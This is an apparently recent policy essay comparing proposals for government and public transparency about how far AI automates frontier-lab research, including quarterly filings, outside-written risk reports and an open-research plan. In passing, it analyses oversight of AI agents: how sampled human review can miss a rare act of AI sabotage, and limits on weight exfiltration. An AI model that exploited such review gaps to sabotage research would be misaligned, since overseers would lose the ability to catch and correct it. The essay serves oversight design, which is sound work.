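None of the laws just described sets a measure of how much of a company's research is done by AI. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the evidence comes from patchy voluntary releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants a federal law to fill the gap. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, set out in detail how compulsory reporting could work. In October, the group proposed a framework to give the government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, which DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

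### Quarterly filings on automated research

Under the August blueprint, developers would have to manage five risks, of which only automated research would have its own reporting scheme. The group gives three reasons. Automation can speed up progress on every other dangerous capability until safety standards fall behind. People oversee less of the research as AI does more of it. And the companies that hold the best evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls have reasons to keep it private.

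The rules would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. California's law exempts companies with little revenue from most of its duties, but these rules would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers. The spending test would exclude few active developers, because a single training run of that size costs about $185 million at $2 per chip-hour, with H100s running at 30% of full speed.

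Every quarter, each developer would report on four broad categories of research work, one of which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The main figures, such as the share of compute in each category that goes to work AI does autonomously, would have to be auditable. An examiner can check chip-hours against logs. A company could supplement these figures with its own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work was worth. It is sensible to give such estimates less priority because they can differ widely. Anthropic's staff polls suggested a twelvefold speed-up, while OpenAI's survey implied one of about 1.3.

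Developers would also report what share of the autonomous work a person examined, and whether human oversight was "meaningful". Oversight is meaningful only if people can intervene before the work feeds into other research, and actually do so. They also need enough information, real control over decisions, and a volume of work small enough to assess properly. The volume can quickly become a problem. Suppose a researcher spends two hours a day checking agents, and an agent's workday is eight hours long. Based on OpenAI's figures, she would have had 4.8 minutes for each hour of agents' work in August, and 2.6 minutes by October.

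The share of changes that people review also needs careful interpretation. If reviewers examine a random 5% of changes and recognise every bad one they see, they have a 5% chance of catching a single act of sabotage and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. A low review rate may therefore reveal repeated bad behaviour but miss a rare and serious act.

The blueprint adapts two forms that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission: the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K, which announces important events. Developers would have to file the adapted 8-K within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated their research.

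Nearly all of this would be confidential and exempt from public records requests. The public would get summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, and the government would publish industry totals once a year. Forecasters would gain much less than officials. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a yearly total could be published after most of such a change had happened. Quarterly totals would be far more useful and would reveal little more about any one company.

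The group leaves open whether the filings would go to a single agency, such as the Department of Commerce, or to several. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the developer or hire an accredited private examiner to do so. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for correcting errors in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or internal use for 72 hours and could ask a court to extend the order. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

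### Companies' own plans, and the bills in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation released its blueprint after cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*. By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledged "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems. Anthropic later drafted a bill, and on October 19 the group raised concerns about the bill's safety standards, how officials would check compliance, and its effect on state laws.

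The companies and the advocacy group agree that outsiders should see more, but disagree about whether companies should be forced to allow it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators on September 12. Four days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments are a step forward but reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for independent audits that companies could not refuse. Executive branch officials have been setting their own terms with developers, partly through a task force under Jay Clayton. The August blueprint objects that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified grounds.

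Congress has considered several narrower duties. In June, two House members from different parties released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar state laws on model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Later that month, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a bill on reporting dangerous capabilities. Both bills concern what a model might do to the public, so neither is aimed at giving forecasters the information they lack about automated research.

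After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote on another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The closest match to the advocacy group's reporting scheme may be a bill that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced on September 24, which would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles that include mandatory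 standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress. The technology coalition Chamber of Progress has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

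Lawmakers who want to cover automated research can draw on detailed suggestions, including the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues. The think tank IFP has asked Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists five kinds of information: the science of AI progress in general, AI's ability to do particular research tasks, each company's progress towards automation, its safeguards and incidents, and the documents that specify how its models should behave.

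### Collecting evidence instead of arguing for safety

In June 2025, before any of the laws described earlier applied, METR published a list of what companies should share about frontier risk. It has since obtained much of its information through voluntary agreements that let companies redact anything non-public.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that developers disclose such information in risk reports that compile the evidence for and against serious risk. The risk reports that developers publish today argue for a conclusion instead. The proposed reports would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and questions that the evidence can't settle. They should include every significant private fact that bears on the risk, but they need not state how high the risk is.

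Redwood prefers this to a safety case for three reasons. Researchers assigned to show that a model is safe may stop looking for evidence that it isn't. The company would probably carry on even if they couldn't show this, so they would face pressure to produce an argument that looks convincing. Experts also disagree so much about the risks that shared evidence is more useful to them than one company's conclusion.

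There is a good argument for requiring developers to demonstrate safety rather than only report signs of risk. Evidence will often be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. Sparse evidence counts against a developer that has to demonstrate safety, but it may make a report on signs of risk look reassuring. Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that a bad one would lead anyone to stop them. It wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. Companies might also include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

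One reader of the proposal doubted that a document's name would affect its contents. Anthropic's record offers some evidence for this view. METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that its August report understated the acceleration. How outside review is arranged therefore probably matters more than whether developers write a risk report or a safety case.

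Redwood proposes that the company publish a narrow redaction policy and flag any redaction that hides something important about risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check whether each redaction followed the policy. They would also say publicly whether each redaction removed key evidence, so that a company couldn't escape criticism by writing a loose policy and following it. Ideally, outsiders with as much access as an employee would write the report.

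Because this would be fairly expensive, Redwood suggests starting with pilots. It is sympathetic to requiring the full version only once AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could do some entry-level technical jobs. By METR's estimates, Anthropic has probably passed the first threshold. AI was already making the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast in October, and algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than that if AI did little to increase compute.

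### Opening the research itself

The "AI 2040" transparency plan would replace most reporting with direct access. It is part of a larger proposal for the United States and China to limit AI development together, with each able to verify what the other does. The public would see nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs immediately. Model weights and some training data would stay secret, inside secure research data centres monitored by auditors from both countries. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models.

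To make the weights hard to steal, the plan would limit the data leaving these centres to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it out would take 23 days at the full rate, and all of it would appear in the public database.

The plan's main argument is that governments will regulate badly unless AI companies are more open. If only company staff understand the newest systems, officials must take advice from people with a stake in the outcome. Openness should also weaken the race between companies, because a company gains little from discovering a better algorithm if its rivals can copy it straight away.

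The drawback is that secret projects elsewhere could also copy the algorithms. A very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan, about 47% under a milder version in which auditors publish redacted reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the secure sites. The plan is based on the view that poor regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, which would justify the higher figure. Whether or not that view is right, the reasoning depends on the agreement with China, because a country that published its companies' methods without one would be giving them away.

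| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Redwood Research | "AI 2040" plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the most | Federal officials | Outside reviewers or authors | Almost everyone |
| What the public sees | Summaries on safety and oversight; yearly industry totals | The report, with important redactions flagged | Nearly all research, but not model weights |
| When | Every quarter, and soon after a material change | Pilots now; full reports once AI speeds up research enough | Immediately |
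| What makes companies comply | Penalties and examinations | Public criticism, or a law | An international agreement with inspections |

### At release or on a schedule

It is simplest to require a report when a company releases a model, because the company is already testing the model and writing a system card. But much of the risk from automated research comes from internal use, which may start months earlier, and a model that the company shelves, like GPT-6.1 Astra, would never need a report. Releases are also hectic, so if a company can't launch until the report is finished, its safety staff will be under heavy pressure to finish quickly. The company would also have one more reason to keep its best model to itself. Requiring the report before internal use would cover the risk earlier but make the rush worse.

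Reports on a fixed schedule are not tied to product launches. The schedule works if each report is still a fair guide when the next one arrives, which requires fairly gradual progress and safeguards with some margin. If a company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it would build in the next six months at the current pace, doubling that pace would cut the margin to three months, and the next quarterly report would arrive just as it ran out.

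The filings on material changes in the August blueprint are meant to catch sudden jumps. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. If that had counted as a material change, the filing would have been due on March 2, five weeks before the model was announced. Otherwise the model would first have appeared in the report for January to March. Large public companies have 40 days to file a 10-Q, so on that timetable the report could have come as late as May 10, a month after the announcement.

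So the benefit depends heavily on what counts as material. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from company reporting, treats this question as more important than how often companies report, and cites an argument for a lower threshold. The blueprint leaves the detailed rules to the regulator, which could set a numerical trigger, such as requiring a filing whenever the automated share of research has risen by ten percentage points since the last report.

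Anthropic's estimates can show how that might work. If the share led by Claude grew at a steady percentage rate from 1% in February to 26% in August, it was about 5% in May and passed 15% in July. A ten-point rule would have alerted officials a month before an August report. Officials could also have used the May report to tell whether the share was multiplying fivefold each quarter, because growth by a constant number of percentage points would have put the share at about 13% instead of 5%.

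Redwood's reports would give some warning of a jump by including what employees expect from upcoming models. Under the "AI 2040" plan, outsiders who knew where to look could watch a jump as it happened.

### Objections that remain

Developers worry most about helping rivals or foreign governments. Under the August blueprint, one government office might hold sensitive figures from every leading American developer, and a single break-in could expose them all. The group proposes strict security, and the damage would also be limited because a thief would learn which company had automated the most research, but not how. Redwood's reviewers would see more valuable material, so Redwood suggests screening them for security and perhaps barring them from taking money from AI companies for five years. Neither safeguard would stop a determined spy, but both proposals would reveal far less than the "AI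 2040" plan.

Lawyers may also turn reports into advertising. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. A clear definition would make bad news harder to leave out, but lawyers would still choose how to describe it. The August blueprint's auditable figures are a better safeguard, because careful wording can do little to soften a number with a fixed definition. But the public would receive only summaries, and Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2 became "not yet by a factor of 2" in such a summary. Redwood's outside authors would have less reason to flatter the company, though they would depend on its staff for information. The "AI 2040" plan avoids the problem by letting people examine the research directly.

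The complaint about burden is more about duplicate reporting than the cost of any one report. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace the patchwork of state rules. The August blueprint would let a federal filing satisfy a state requirement only if it covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still ask for more, so Londono's objection stands. The direct costs look manageable for such large companies. IFP would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every 11 hours in the third quarter. The "AI 2040" plan would cost far more because it needs secure research sites and permanent international inspection.

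Deciding what to count is a harder problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training system is already self-improvement, and whether it matters if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan relies on measurements nobody has agreed on, and that the plan would have the government develop them with the companies being measured.

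The August blueprint partly avoids this by counting compute for autonomous work instead of trying to define self-improvement. But "autonomous" is ambiguous too. If agents run experiments that use 60% of a company's research compute, and a person approves each plan with one click, the company could report its autonomous share as either 60% or zero. The institute also notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a critical incident. A similar delay here would take up nearly half of the scheme's nine years.

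Companies may also prefer not to measure what they would have to report. The August blueprint specifies the measures and requires companies to keep records, so they couldn't just stop measuring. It promises not to punish truthful disclosure, but a high figure could still lead to an examination, stricter reporting duties or a halt under the company's own safety framework. Redwood acknowledges that staff might share less internally if they knew an outsider would write about it. Even the "AI 2040" plan would give companies a reason to do some research outside the monitored sites.

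Random checks would discourage companies from reporting a low figure. Suppose a company says that 20% of its research compute goes to autonomous work, and the true share is 40%. An examiner who picked 100 chip-hours at random from its logs would expect to find 40 spent on autonomous work. If the company's figure were right, she would find 30 or more only about 1% of the time. The company could still cheat by leaving some chips out of the logs, but outsiders can already estimate its total compute fairly well, so she would notice if a large share were missing.
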